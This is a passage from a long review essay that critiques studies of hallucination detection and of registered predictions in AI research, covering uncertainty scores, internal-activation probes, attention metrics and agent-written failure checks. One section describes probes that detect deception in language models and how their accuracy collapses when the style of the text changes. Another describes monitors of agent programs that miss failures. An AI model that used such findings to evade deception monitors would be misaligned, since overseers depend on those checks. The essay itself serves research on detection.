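Pawar and colleagues also found useful information in token probabilities. Their score combines the model's average uncertainty about each token with how much its confidence varied between samples. Among questions whose samples formed a single group, the median score was higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of seven benchmarks. But depending on the benchmark, 21 to 56 percent of these hallucinations scored below the median correct answer, compared with about 50 percent expected from a useless score.

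### Predictions about errors that build on one another

When a model writes a long answer, it builds on the sentences it has already written, so a model that has invented a book may go on to invent its publisher and plot. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) predicted that detectors based on a model's own uncertainty would miss many of these later errors.

The theory compares the model with a stronger one, called the oracle. For each token x that could come next, it defines the disagreement between them as

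δ(x) = ln p_M(x) − ln p_O(x),

where p_M and p_O are the probabilities that the model and the oracle give to the token. Chakrabarti calls the average of δ over tokens drawn from the model the bias, and its variance the risk. As with any variable, the average of δ² equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so the total squared disagreement is bias² + risk.

Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the oracle gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then δ is −0.59 for the first token and 1.61 for the second, so the bias is 0.51 and the risk is 1.21. If the oracle also gave each token 0.5, the bias and risk would both be zero. The model's probabilities, and therefore its entropy, are the same in both cases, so a detector that uses only p_M can't distinguish them. Semantic entropy can't distinguish ten answers of "Sydney" from ten answers of "Canberra" for the same reason.

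Chakrabarti adds some assumptions about training and text generation. Training reduces the average gap between a model and the oracle but does much less to reduce the spread. Once the model has chosen a token, everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. Its uncertainty about the next token, by contrast, depends on how easily it can continue the sentence, and soon returns to normal. Four numbered predictions follow:

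1. As models get larger, risk makes up a growing share of the squared disagreement, with rarer but more extreme cases.
2. When a model starts to fabricate, its choice of a token turns risk into bias.
3. After that, the model's entropy quickly returns to normal while the risk persists.
4. A detector that uses only p_M can't measure risk and can't effectively detect the fabrications it causes.

The first prediction held for the Qwen3 models, where the share of risk rose from 31 percent at 1.7 billion parameters to 49 percent at 14 billion. To test the second, Chakrabarti used the oracle to reduce the variance of δ during generation while keeping its mean fixed. This cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35 to 74 percent across six models. Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and describes these figures as a ceiling.

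The evidence for the third prediction is weaker than it first appears. After the start of a fabrication, half of the rise in entropy disappeared in less than one token, while the standard deviation of δ took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens, only a few words, to fall by half. Both then settled slightly above their earlier levels. For the 8-billion-parameter model, entropy rose from 0.57 before the fabrication to 0.63 well after it, and the standard deviation rose by a similar proportion, from 0.75 to 0.82. The difference between them may therefore be too brief to explain why a detector would miss a claim several sentences later.

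The paper's title also needs some qualification, because larger models hallucinated less overall, even though their hallucinations had a steeper relative rise over the course of a response. On one benchmark, a web search supported 75 percent of the largest Qwen3 model's claims and 37 percent of the smallest one's.

### The blindness test

To test the fourth prediction, Chakrabarti used 25 responses to each prompt. For each claim that a web search did not support, a language model classified each of the 25 responses as implying the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The claim's score was the entropy of the distribution of responses across these three groups. Chakrabarti then compared the first unsupported claim in a response with the unsupported claims that came directly after it.

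The later claims scored 28 to 34 percent lower than the first ones in all four models tested. In the largest model, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167. The later claims also outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one (10,900 to 2,858), so a detector that misses them misses most of the fabrications in this sample.

However, the test compared unsupported claims only with each other. If supported claims averaged 0.05, a detector could still separate them from later fabrications at 0.167. If they averaged 0.20, the detector would do worse than guessing. Chakrabarti acknowledges that the study doesn't compare how well detectors perform. A direct test of the prediction would report one AUROC for first fabrications and another for later ones, each measured against supported claims from similar positions in the response.

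The scores may also be low because all 25 responses started from the original prompt, so most of them would not contain the invention that a later claim builds on. If one response invents a book and then describes its plot, the others may never mention the book. All 25 might then neither imply nor contradict the description, which the detector would count as agreement, giving an entropy of zero. SelfCheckGPT's simplest version would give the same claim a high score, because no other response supports it. Chakrabarti describes how to apply that method to the same responses but reports the comparison only for semantic entropy.

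Chakrabarti derived the predictions from stated assumptions, but mentions no preregistration and presents the predictions together with the results. Readers therefore can't check whether Chakrabarti made them before seeing the data. Chakrabarti also doesn't specify how large an effect would count as success. The first half of the fourth prediction is true by definition, and Farquhar and colleagues had already written in 2024 that semantic entropy does not catch systematic errors. The new empirical claim is that these errors are common later in a response, and the result could have gone the other way.

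### What a detector needs from outside the model

Chakrabarti concludes that detectors without access to a model's internals need an "external referent", a source of information other than the model. This could be a search engine, a trusted document or another model. To help catch errors that the first model repeats in every answer, the source must respond differently to right and wrong answers that the first model gives with equal consistency.

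A second model can help tell the first model's unanimous errors from its unanimous correct answers if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it disagrees with 90 percent of the unanimous errors and 10 percent of the unanimous correct answers. Flagging disagreement then gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.90. If the second model shares more of the errors and disagrees with only 40 percent of them, the AUROC falls to 0.65. If it disagrees with right and wrong answers equally often, the AUROC is 0.5, however capable the model is.

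*Too Consistent to Detect* found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B, a model from a different developer, made a self-consistent error. The researchers therefore gave the answering model's response to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and took a weighted average of that probe's score and the score from a probe on the answering model. This raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when they tested the probes on the question set used for training, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they tested them on the other set.

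Some of this improvement may come from extra knowledge stored in the second model. On science questions answered by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, that model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the score to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. When the second model was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best weight for the original probe was zero. A user with access to a much stronger model could instead ask it the question directly.

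Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used only the text of the answers. They measured how similar a model's answers were to each other and subtracted those answers' similarity to the answers of other models of about the same size. A model gets a high score if it always gives the same answer while the others give different ones.

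They also ran a stratified test, sorting answers into thirds by how much the model's repeated answers differed. Disagreement between models separated wrong answers from right ones best in the third with the most consistent repeated answers, where semantic entropy provides the least information. With the same total number of samples, adding the between-model disagreement score to the score for one model's repeated answers raised the average AUROC on all ten tasks, by as much as 0.15 on questions that require combining several facts.

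The gain was small on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute such small gains to questions with several valid answers, which make models disagree even when they are right. They also warn that disagreement between models is less useful when their training data is similar, and models that learned from similar web text may share the same misconceptions. If this is the main problem, the gain should stay small even on questions about misconceptions that have only one valid answer, because other models should repeat the same wrong answer. The gain should increase on those questions if the problem is the variety of valid answers.

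*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* proposes retraining the model so that its answers vary more when it is uncertain. This could reveal uncertainty that the model's usual answers hide, but it adds no new information about the question and would not help detect wrong answers about which the model is fully confident.

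## Internal signals whose shape was derived before measurement

Many researchers look for signs of error inside the model instead of comparing its answers. A model has thousands of activations in each of dozens of layers, so a search through them will usually find something that correlates with errors. A theory that predicts an internal signal is easier to refute if it also specifies the signal's form in advance, such as how many dimensions the signal occupies or where each input should fall.

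### Beliefs about a hidden process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) derived the shape of such a signal for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. The network receives only the tokens, so to predict the next ones well it must estimate which state the process is in. Anyone who knows the process can calculate the ideal estimate after every sequence without examining a network.

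Their simplest example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three states, depending on whether a 0, a 1 or a random digit comes next. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 0. The process was either in the "0 next" state (weight 1/3) and has moved to "1 next", or in the "random next" state (weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6) and has moved to "0 next". After rescaling, the observer gives "1 next" a probability of 2/3 and "0 next" a probability of 1/3.

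| Tokens seen | 0 next | 1 next | Random next | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The three state probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Shai and colleagues call the arrangement of these points the belief state geometry. This process produces only seven points. The last two rows of the table give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after it, which is certain to be 0 in the second-to-last row and has a 25 percent chance of being 0 in the last row.

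For another three-state process, Mess3, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and recorded the 64 activations in its final layer, a, for each input. They used linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that brought Wa + c as close as possible to the ideal beliefs for those inputs. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal.

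Shai and colleagues write that they anticipated this result, but they don't mention preregistering it. They still could not have adjusted the prediction to fit the network, because the hidden process determines every point of the predicted shape. They could only have chosen which processes to report, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

### Whether a linear map could find any shape

Because the researchers fitted the map to the predicted points, the map might have produced the fractal from activations that didn't contain it. With 64 weights and a constant for each coordinate, a linear map can usually send any 65 inputs to any 65 points, so a good fit on a few inputs would be no evidence that the activations contained the fractal.

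Shai and colleagues therefore fitted the map to 20 percent of the data and tested it on the other 80 percent, where the error was about the same. They also shuffled the beliefs, so that the target was still a fractal but each input was paired with the wrong point. A map fitted to the shuffled beliefs sent every input to the center of the triangle. They repeated the analysis at several stages of training and found that the fractal emerged gradually, so it did not come from the network's design alone.

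These controls show that the activations contain the fractal, but not that the network tracks beliefs about the hidden state. In Mess3, the distances between beliefs closely match the distances between next-token predictions. The final layer has to encode those predictions, so it might contain the fractal even if the network tracked nothing else.

A second process, RRXOR, separates these explanations. It has 36 possible beliefs, and many of them give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where R² is the share of variation explained) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers, which also gave the regression more weights to adjust. The theory allows for this because the final layer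 can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token, but it did not predict which layers would contain the geometry.

The theory does not imply that a linear map should work. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. A failed regression would therefore have been weaker evidence against the theory than the successful one is for it, because the network might still have tracked the beliefs in another form.

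Two papers from 2025 made the predictions more specific. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* derives the expected shape of the intermediate activations, given the limits on how a transformer can combine information from earlier tokens. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* compares rival shapes, using ordinary networks and sequences whose smallest generator requires the mathematics of quantum states. The activations fit the beliefs calculated from that generator better than those from a classical approximation based on the last three tokens. The researchers also compared the errors with those of the same network before training, which indicates how much of the fit a flexible map could achieve by itself.

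Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, compared two rival shapes with a test that doesn't need a fitted map. They ran five hidden processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single token, so nothing in the data directly indicated that there were five. Beliefs about each process vary in two dimensions, so a network that tracked the five separately would need 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while one that tracked every combination of states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

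Shai and colleagues counted how many dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation in the activations. The count should be 10 if the network tracks the processes separately and 135 if it tracks them jointly. During training it fell to about 10, and larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. Fitted linear maps also recovered the predicted shape for each of the five processes. The researchers also predicted that networks would still tend to track the processes separately when the processes interacted in a way that made this less accurate. In that case the networks tracked them separately at first and gradually added dimensions. The paper lists these predictions before the experiments, but that doesn't show when the researchers made them.

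### Hidden processes in ordinary text

The 2024 experiments used processes with three to five states and two or three tokens. Nobody can write down the hidden process behind ordinary English, so nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search through a large pretrained language model for groups of features that form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Only one group passed both a prediction test and a test in which the researchers intervened on the model. Because no shape was calculated in advance, this approach is closer to the search team's method from the first section.

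*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) adds a known process to otherwise ordinary text. While a language model wrote, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, which subtly influenced its word choice. At each token, the direction had a 95 percent chance of staying the same and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbors on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on 400,000 of these documents and calculated the ideal beliefs about which direction was active.

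A linear map from the new network's activations to these beliefs had an R² of 0.49 on fresh documents. A control network, trained on text that switched between the eight directions in no particular order, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the fit required no knowledge of the ring. The theory also implies that the two networks should perform equally well before the first switch in a document, because knowing the ring doesn't help there, and they did.

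Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each of the eight directions. The averages appeared to form a ring, but the ring disappeared from the two dimensions with the most variation when Jerpelea used only tokens before the first switch. Just after a switch, the activations may still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbor. This alone would pull neighboring averages together and create a ring.

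Jerpelea then looked for any plane in which the averages formed a circle in the right order. The best circle explained 38 percent of the variation, but a random order would explain 2/7 on average, or about 29 percent (eight averages can differ in seven independent ways, and a circle uses two of them). The ranking is better evidence, because the true order explained more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, while in the control networks it ranked near the middle. Jerpelea chose this analysis after the ring disappeared from the first one and reports the result for one of twelve layers. But even with twelve attempts, the true order would come first by luck at most about 0.5 percent of the time.

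### Attention as transport

Transformers pass information between tokens through attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights, adding up to 1, to the tokens from which that token takes information. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) treats these weights as flows and measures how easily information can move. Its main measure, conductance, is based on splitting the tokens into two groups. The value for a split is the total weight that crosses between the groups divided by all the weight given and received by the group with the smaller total. A head's conductance is the lowest value for any split.

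Suppose each of four tokens attends equally to itself and every earlier token. The third token gives 2/3 of its attention to the first two, and the fourth gives 2/4, so 1.17 units of attention cross between the halves. The later half gives 2 units and receives 0.83, for a total of 2.83. The conductance of this split is 1.17/2.83, or 0.41.

Dahlem and colleagues prove that for this even pattern, no split between earlier and later tokens has a conductance below 0.2, however long the text is. If each token instead attends only to the last ten tokens, a split in the middle of a 1,000-token text has a conductance of at most 10/500 = 0.02. Low conductance therefore indicates a bottleneck and high conductance indicates attention spread thinly over many tokens, and either might accompany an error.

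The paper's central theorem concerns detectors based on an attention matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Suppose the second of two tokens attends only to the first. The matrix on the left lists each token's attention weights in a row, and the matrix on the right reverses the direction of attention.

| | To token 1 | To token 2 | | To token 1 | To token 2 |
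|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 0 | 0 | | 0 | 1 |
| From token 2 | 1 | 0 | | 0 | 0 |

Both matrices have singular values of 1 and 0, so a detector that uses only these values must give them the same score. The theorem extends this to every matrix and its reverse, and to related measures used in several published detectors. Semantic entropy similarly can't distinguish unanimous right answers from unanimous wrong ones.

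The theorem is correct, but it matters less for most chatbots than for models such as BERT, in which tokens can attend in both directions. In a model that writes one token at a time, tokens can't attend to later ones, so the reversed matrix never occurs. A detector for such a model has to distinguish forward patterns from each other, and the theorem does not rule that out.

### What the transport theory predicted

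Dahlem and colleagues label each of their main claims as a theorem, a prediction derived from theory or an empirical observation. The labels help readers see how the claims depend on each other, but they do not show which predictions were made before the measurements. Dahlem and colleagues also mention no registration.

The main prediction is that hallucinations will be associated with low conductance on some sets of questions and high conductance on others. The researchers gave several models correct and hallucinated answers from three benchmarks, sorted the answers into thirds by conductance, and compared the results. The last column covers three conductance-related measures on five combinations of model and attention type.

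| Benchmark | AUROC of answer length alone | Where hallucinations clustered | AUROC after controlling for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.96 | Lowest third (47.5%) | 0.55–0.84 |
| MedHallu | 0.74 | Highest third (45.1%) | 0.53–0.68 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.56 | Evenly spread | 0.53–0.61 |

The direction reversed between HaluEval and MedHallu, but this was not a severe test of the theory, which implies only that the direction *can* differ and doesn't specify which benchmark should show which direction. The opposite pattern would also have fitted the theory, as would the same direction on both benchmarks if one kind of failure had been more common in both.

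Length could also explain the reversal. Hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones on HaluEval and slightly shorter on MedHallu. If estimated conductance falls as answers get longer, the direction would reverse even if attention had nothing to do with the errors. To control for this, Dahlem and colleagues compared answers of similar length. However, they reported the higher of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so the last column can't show a reversal. When they checked the direction within groups of similar length, it was consistent for only 7 of 12 model-benchmark pairs. They attribute the inconsistency to noisy estimates.

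They handled another surprise well. A measure of how far a matrix differs from its reverse had an AUROC of 0.82 on HaluEval for one small model, Pythia-160M, but was much less useful for most others. After seeing this, they suggested that the cause was how Pythia encodes token positions. They then tested newer models, found AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.65, and concluded that the high value was specific to that version of Pythia.

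### Detectors compared without a derived shape

In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) compared three statistics without deriving which should work best. The hidden score and matrix entropy measure how spread out a response's activations are, and the attention score measures how much each token attends to itself. They gave a Llama model questions with correct or incorrect numerical answers and reported each statistic's AUROC at the best of 32 layers. The table gives the results for the largest errors, with the best layer in parentheses.

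| Subject | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.92 (30) | 0.92 (30) | 0.86 (31) |
| Historical dates | 0.69 (16) | 0.56 (16) | 0.75 (16) |
| Counting words | 0.53 (14) | 0.53 (30) | 0.65 (16) |
| All three | 0.57 (30) | 0.56 (30) | 0.60 (30) |

Someone who had tested only multiplication would have chosen the wrong statistic and the wrong layer for historical dates. Choosing the best of 32 layers also makes the results somewhat optimistic, because it favors layers that scored well by chance. The hidden score's performance depended on the type of error. Across all subjects, its AUROC was 0.94 for irrelevant responses but only 0.03 for self-contradictory ones, which it almost always ranked below correct responses.

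Scores fell when Yeats and colleagues pooled the subjects because the statistics varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. To correct for this, they compared each response with copies in which they had changed the number slightly. For the smallest errors, this raised the hidden score's pooled AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96. They devised the correction after seeing the problem and tested it on the same three subjects, so it still needs testing on a new subject.

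In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) proposed that the signal is a single direction, equal to a model's average activations on hallucinated answers minus its average activations on correct ones. Across three models and three datasets, a detector that used only this direction had an average AUROC of 0.834, while a linear probe on all the activations reached 0.952. A probe that could also detect curved boundaries did no better than the linear probe. This supports their account, because a more complicated signal could have given the curved probe an advantage.

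Lee and colleagues also found that removing this direction reduced the AUROC to 0.499, which they take as confirmation that the direction is necessary. But the AUROC would have fallen to about 0.5 whatever form the signal took. Removing the direction makes the averages of the two groups identical, and their probe uses logistic regression, which learns nothing from two groups with the same average.

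The directions found in different datasets were nearly unrelated. Lee and colleagues measured their similarity by the absolute value of the cosine, which is 1 for identical or opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.12 between datasets, 0.013 between random directions, and 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different categories of question. They conclude that the datasets contain different kinds of hallucination, each with its own direction. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and a way of writing false answers. A probe that detected such features of the text would also give similar directions for the two halves and different ones for the other datasets. Putting the same kind of error into two formats would help distinguish these explanations.

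On TruthfulQA, a probe for one Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.943 on answers supplied by the benchmark. In a small test, Lee and colleagues applied the direction from those answers to answers the model wrote itself, and the AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. Dahlem and colleagues also used supplied answers, as did Yeats and colleagues, so their detectors may not work on a model's own errors either.

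## How registered predictions came out in five studies of 2026

A probe will fail when the data format changes if it learned the format of its training data, or if it reads a real but weak signal. Researchers can try to separate such explanations by specifying in advance what each one predicts. Five studies from 2026 report doing this, and each reports failed predictions. A prediction may fail because the theory is wrong, because the researchers made a wrong auxiliary assumption, such as a bad estimate of one of the theory's inputs, or because they set a threshold that even a true theory would often miss.

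### Four accounts of a deception signal

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive from honest responses in Google's Gemma 3 models (1 billion to 27 billion parameters). The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but did much worse when the style of the text changed. Kumar compared four accounts of what the probes detect. Deception might lie along one direction in the activations, occupy a subspace of several dimensions, or form a cone, in which several directions combine only in positive amounts. Alternatively, the probes might detect only entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token.

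An online summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* gives some of the paper's thresholds. If deception has a single direction, a probe trained on one kind of deception should reach an AUROC of at least 0.90 on other kinds. If the probes detect entropy, their scores should correlate strongly with it, and their AUROC should fall sharply once the researcher removes the part of the signal that entropy explains.

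The results counted against the entropy account. The strongest correlation was 0.454, and removing entropy's contribution lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004, whereas the AUROC of a probe that measured only entropy would have fallen to about 0.5.

Kumar also rejects the single-direction account, partly because the dimension along which the activations varied most gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. But an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, defined by its weights, and these probes scored at least 0.998. The low figure shows only that deception was not the most prominent difference in the activations. Work on unsupervised truth detectors sometimes found the same for truth. The poor transfer between kinds of deception is better evidence against one shared direction.

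The subspace account had mixed results. No subspace passed a permutation test, but probes that used five or more dimensions recovered the signal. Kumar concludes that many features carry the signal together, each too weak to pass the test alone.

Kumar tested the probes on eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and Shakespearean English. According to the summary, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 on the 27-billion-parameter one. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four, where they reached 0.979 and 0.983. Kumar concludes that the original probes failed because their training data was too narrow. This is a fair test of robustness to style because the probes had not seen the four test styles. But Kumar produced the deceptive responses with system prompts that told the model to deceive, so the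 probes may be detecting the instruction, and adding more styles would not rule that out.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) supports part of Kumar's conclusion. Probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of 0.606 to 0.874 on three others. Probes trained on those three, using only 100 dimensions of the activations, reached 0.869 to 0.950. The information was present, but the original probes learned a direction that did not transfer well. These results don't show that the information consists of many weak features, because a separate cue in each dataset would also produce them.

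What Kumar registered is unclear. The summary describes the four accounts as preregistered, but the paper's abstract doesn't mention registration, and neither gives a registry or a date, so readers can't tell from them whether the thresholds came before the results.

### A prediction that came out backwards

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, tested whether a model's activation space is more curved where it carries more meaning. Holonomy is the angle an arrow turns when someone carries it around a closed loop without twisting it. On a flat floor, the arrow comes back pointing the same way. On a globe, someone could start at the equator with the arrow pointing north, walk to the North Pole, walk down to a point on the equator a quarter of the way around the world to the east, and return along the equator. The arrow would now point east, a turn of 90 degrees.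 Dividing the angle by the area inside the loop gives the curvature.

Richards measured this for small loops in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, using how the model's next layer transforms each step around the loop. Richards defined the plane of each loop with two directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features match recognizable concepts. An active plane used two features that were active in the passage, and a control plane used one active and one inactive feature.

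The registered prediction was that active planes would have at least 25 percent more holonomy. Richards tested it on 390 passages and found about 26 percent less, with a 95 percent interval of 14 to 36 percent less. The data clearly show a decrease, which Richards calls material, meaning large enough to matter. But the registered threshold of a 25 percent increase corresponds to a 20 percent decrease (1/1.25 = 0.8), and the interval includes decreases smaller than that. If the registered rule had applied in both directions, it would have returned "inconclusive" for a material decrease.

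Richards also registered a prediction that holonomy would rise from random planes to control planes to active ones. The random planes differed so much in size that Richards could not compare all three kinds fairly. The plan covered this case, so the verdict was "undefined" instead of "failed".

The failure counts against the idea that holonomy concentrates on active features, at least in this model and layer. Richards had offered that idea as a possibility worth testing, without deriving it from an account of why meaning should curve the space. Richards acknowledges that the reversal does not show that meaning reduces curvature. The active planes used the strongest usable pair of features, while the controls had only one active feature, so the strength or number of active features could explain the difference. Distortion of the arrow by the loops, including stretching, is another possible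 cause. In a check made after the registered analysis, differences in this distortion explained about 40 percent of the variation in the gap between the two kinds of plane. Richards proposes an experiment that would match the strength and number of active features and control for the distortion.

### A transition that never appeared

Fukushima's failed prediction about groups of debating agents, described in the first section, had a clearer cause. In the theory, each agent reads fewer messages as the "crowding level" rises. Fukushima predicted that groups could no longer settle on the wrong answer above a level of 0.435 ± 0.03. To test this, Fukushima started some groups with at most a quarter of agents on the correct side, and would place this transition at the level where fewer than 20 percent of these groups reached a wrong consensus after eight rounds.

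Fukushima ran 1,414 group debates. The share of groups that reached a wrong consensus fell from 98 percent at the lowest crowding level to 75 percent at the highest, and stayed far above 20 percent throughout.

One cause was a wrong input to the calculation, the estimate of how strongly an agent leans toward the correct answer before it reads any messages. Fukushima had measured this lean on 17 claims, and the average corresponds to choosing the correct side about 72 percent of the time. On the four claims that the groups debated, the figure was 54 to 63 percent. When Fukushima used each claim's own value and kept the measured influence of each message, the theory predicted a wrong consensus in 93 to 100 percent of the groups that started mostly wrong. The observed rates were 75 to 99 percent.

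The test was also badly designed. The theory describes where a group eventually settles, but the debates stopped after eight rounds. When Fukushima simulated eight rounds with the original inputs, the rate of wrong consensus fell below 20 percent only at a crowding level of 0.63. The experiment would therefore have rejected the prediction of 0.435 even if every input had been right. But the short debates can't explain the whole failure. At a crowding level of 1.0, the same simulation predicted a wrong consensus in 0.1 percent of these groups, but the observed rate was 75 percent.

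### A threshold missed by one case

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied AI agents that write programs to play games, manage servers or compile reports. An agent improves its program over several rounds and then leaves it to run alone. Some programs include checks meant to raise an alarm when the agent's assumptions stop holding. The researchers changed the environment, for example by making the divers in a submarine rescue game swim away, and counted a program as failing if it lost more than half of its performance.

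They reasoned that agents that improve a program using only its score have no incentive to write good checks for failures. The evidence mostly supported this. Checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed 52 to 89 percent of failures in four of the five domains. In the rescue game, for instance, one program checked that reaching a diver added a passenger. Once the divers fled, the submarine never reached one, so the check never returned a result.

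The researchers also built a general monitor that learns what normal runs look like and raises an alarm when a run departs from them. They registered the prediction that it would miss at most 10 percent of failures and fewer than the programs' own checks. In the game Kangaroo it missed 4 of 34, or 12 percent, so the prediction failed by one miss. If the monitor's true miss rate were exactly 10 percent and the cases were independent, it would miss four or more about 45 percent of the time. The second part of the prediction held easily, with a miss rate 36 percentage points lower than that of the programs' own checks.

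The same prediction failed in the opposite way in an earlier round of the submarine game. The monitor missed only 5 percent of failures, but its advantage over the programs' own checks was too uncertain to count. Cao and colleagues list both results as "failed", so readers have to check the numbers to see that the prediction failed in different ways. Registering its two halves separately would have made the difference clear.

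The predictions were further off when the researchers told Codex that only a failed check could call it back to repair its program. They had predicted that its checks would still miss at least 30 percent of failures in the submarine game, but the checks missed 6 percent, compared with 69 percent under the usual instructions. In the report-writing task, they had predicted that the checks would miss at least half of failures, but the checks missed none of 122. These errors were too large for the choice of threshold to explain. The researchers had underestimated what Codex could do once it knew the purpose of the checks. Given the same instructions, three open models still missed 84 to 100 percent of failures in the report-writing task, so this explanation doesn't fit every agent.

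### Ledgers that include the failures

Cao and colleagues list all 120 of their registered predictions. Of these, 69 held, 36 failed, 14 were undetermined and one held for four of five models. Some of the 120 were rules for interpreting a result and predicted no direction. The researchers counted these as "held" if the result met the threshold, so the 69 successes were not all equally risky predictions.

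*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) includes a similar ledger for its study of rules that a model learns and then loses within one training run. In the main example, a small model trained on web text should prefer "she" to "he" when completing "Sue cried because". It did so on 94 percent of test sentences early in training and on almost none by the end, although the training text still contained evidence for the rule. Li and Sreedhar's theory is that a rule survives if the text supports it more often than it supports a competing habit, in this case a general tendency to write "he".

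| What the predictions concerned | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Which rules survive in two sets of text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same pattern in public models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ranking rules by their support | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| What happens inside the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Destroying a rule by editing the text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Restoring a rule by adding support | 3 | 3 | 2 |
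| Adding the support earlier or later | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Destroying a second rule ("a" or "an") | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Transfer to new kinds of test sentences | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 22 | 12 | 8 |

Li and Sreedhar call a prediction unscoreable if the measuring instrument fails a check or an edit to the text damages unrelated abilities. This rule could hide failures, but they fixed it in advance, and it excluded at least one success. In that case, an edit destroyed the pronoun rule as predicted but also damaged the model's choice between "a" and "an". The success rate is 65 percent if unscoreable predictions are excluded and 52 percent if they count as failures.

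The two ranking predictions tested the theory most directly. The first was that rules with a higher ratio of supporting to competing evidence would end with higher accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.8 in one condition and −0.5 in the other two, but each correlation covered only three or four rules, so none is strong evidence. The second prediction was that the rules the model lost would have the lowest ratios, but the two lost rules, both about gender, had a ratio of 6.94, higher than the ratios of two rules the model kept (2.50 and 4.85).

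This could mean that the theory is wrong, but the program that counted the evidence was faulty. It recognized a girl's name only if the name was a single token, and it found no cases in the web text. After seeing the results, Li and Sreedhar tried a simpler count of adjacent words. This count gave the lost rules ratios of 0.46 and 0.50, the only ones below 1, as the theory would suggest.

The attempts to restore the pronoun rule are harder to reconcile with the theory. Li and Sreedhar predicted that the rule would return if they added as much support as it had in a set of children's stories where it survived. The rule did not return, even with three times as much support. With the matching amount, supporting evidence for the added names outnumbered competing evidence by more than 3,000 to 1, compared with about 8 to 1 in the stories. The rule's failure to return met one of the study's seven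 "falsifiers", outcomes that Li and Sreedhar had agreed in advance would refute a claim.

They conclude that a rule is easy to destroy and hard to restore, but the two edits were not exact opposites. They destroyed the rule by changing pronouns in the stories, and tried to restore it by adding sentences to web text, using names that did not appear in the test. The model may have learned the rule for the added names without applying it to the names in the test.

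Li and Sreedhar state in their abstract that one statistic, the frequency of supporting evidence, predicts which rules survive. Their record of predictions supports a weaker claim. They correctly predicted which rules would survive in two very different sets of text, but they could not use that statistic to rank the rules. They acknowledge that the boundary between surviving and lost rules is unknown.

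### What the failures can teach

The table compares the main failures and the records behind them.

| Study | Registered prediction | Result | Likely problem | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Probes reach 0.90 on other kinds of deception | Poor transfer | Theory of a single shared direction | No registry or date named |
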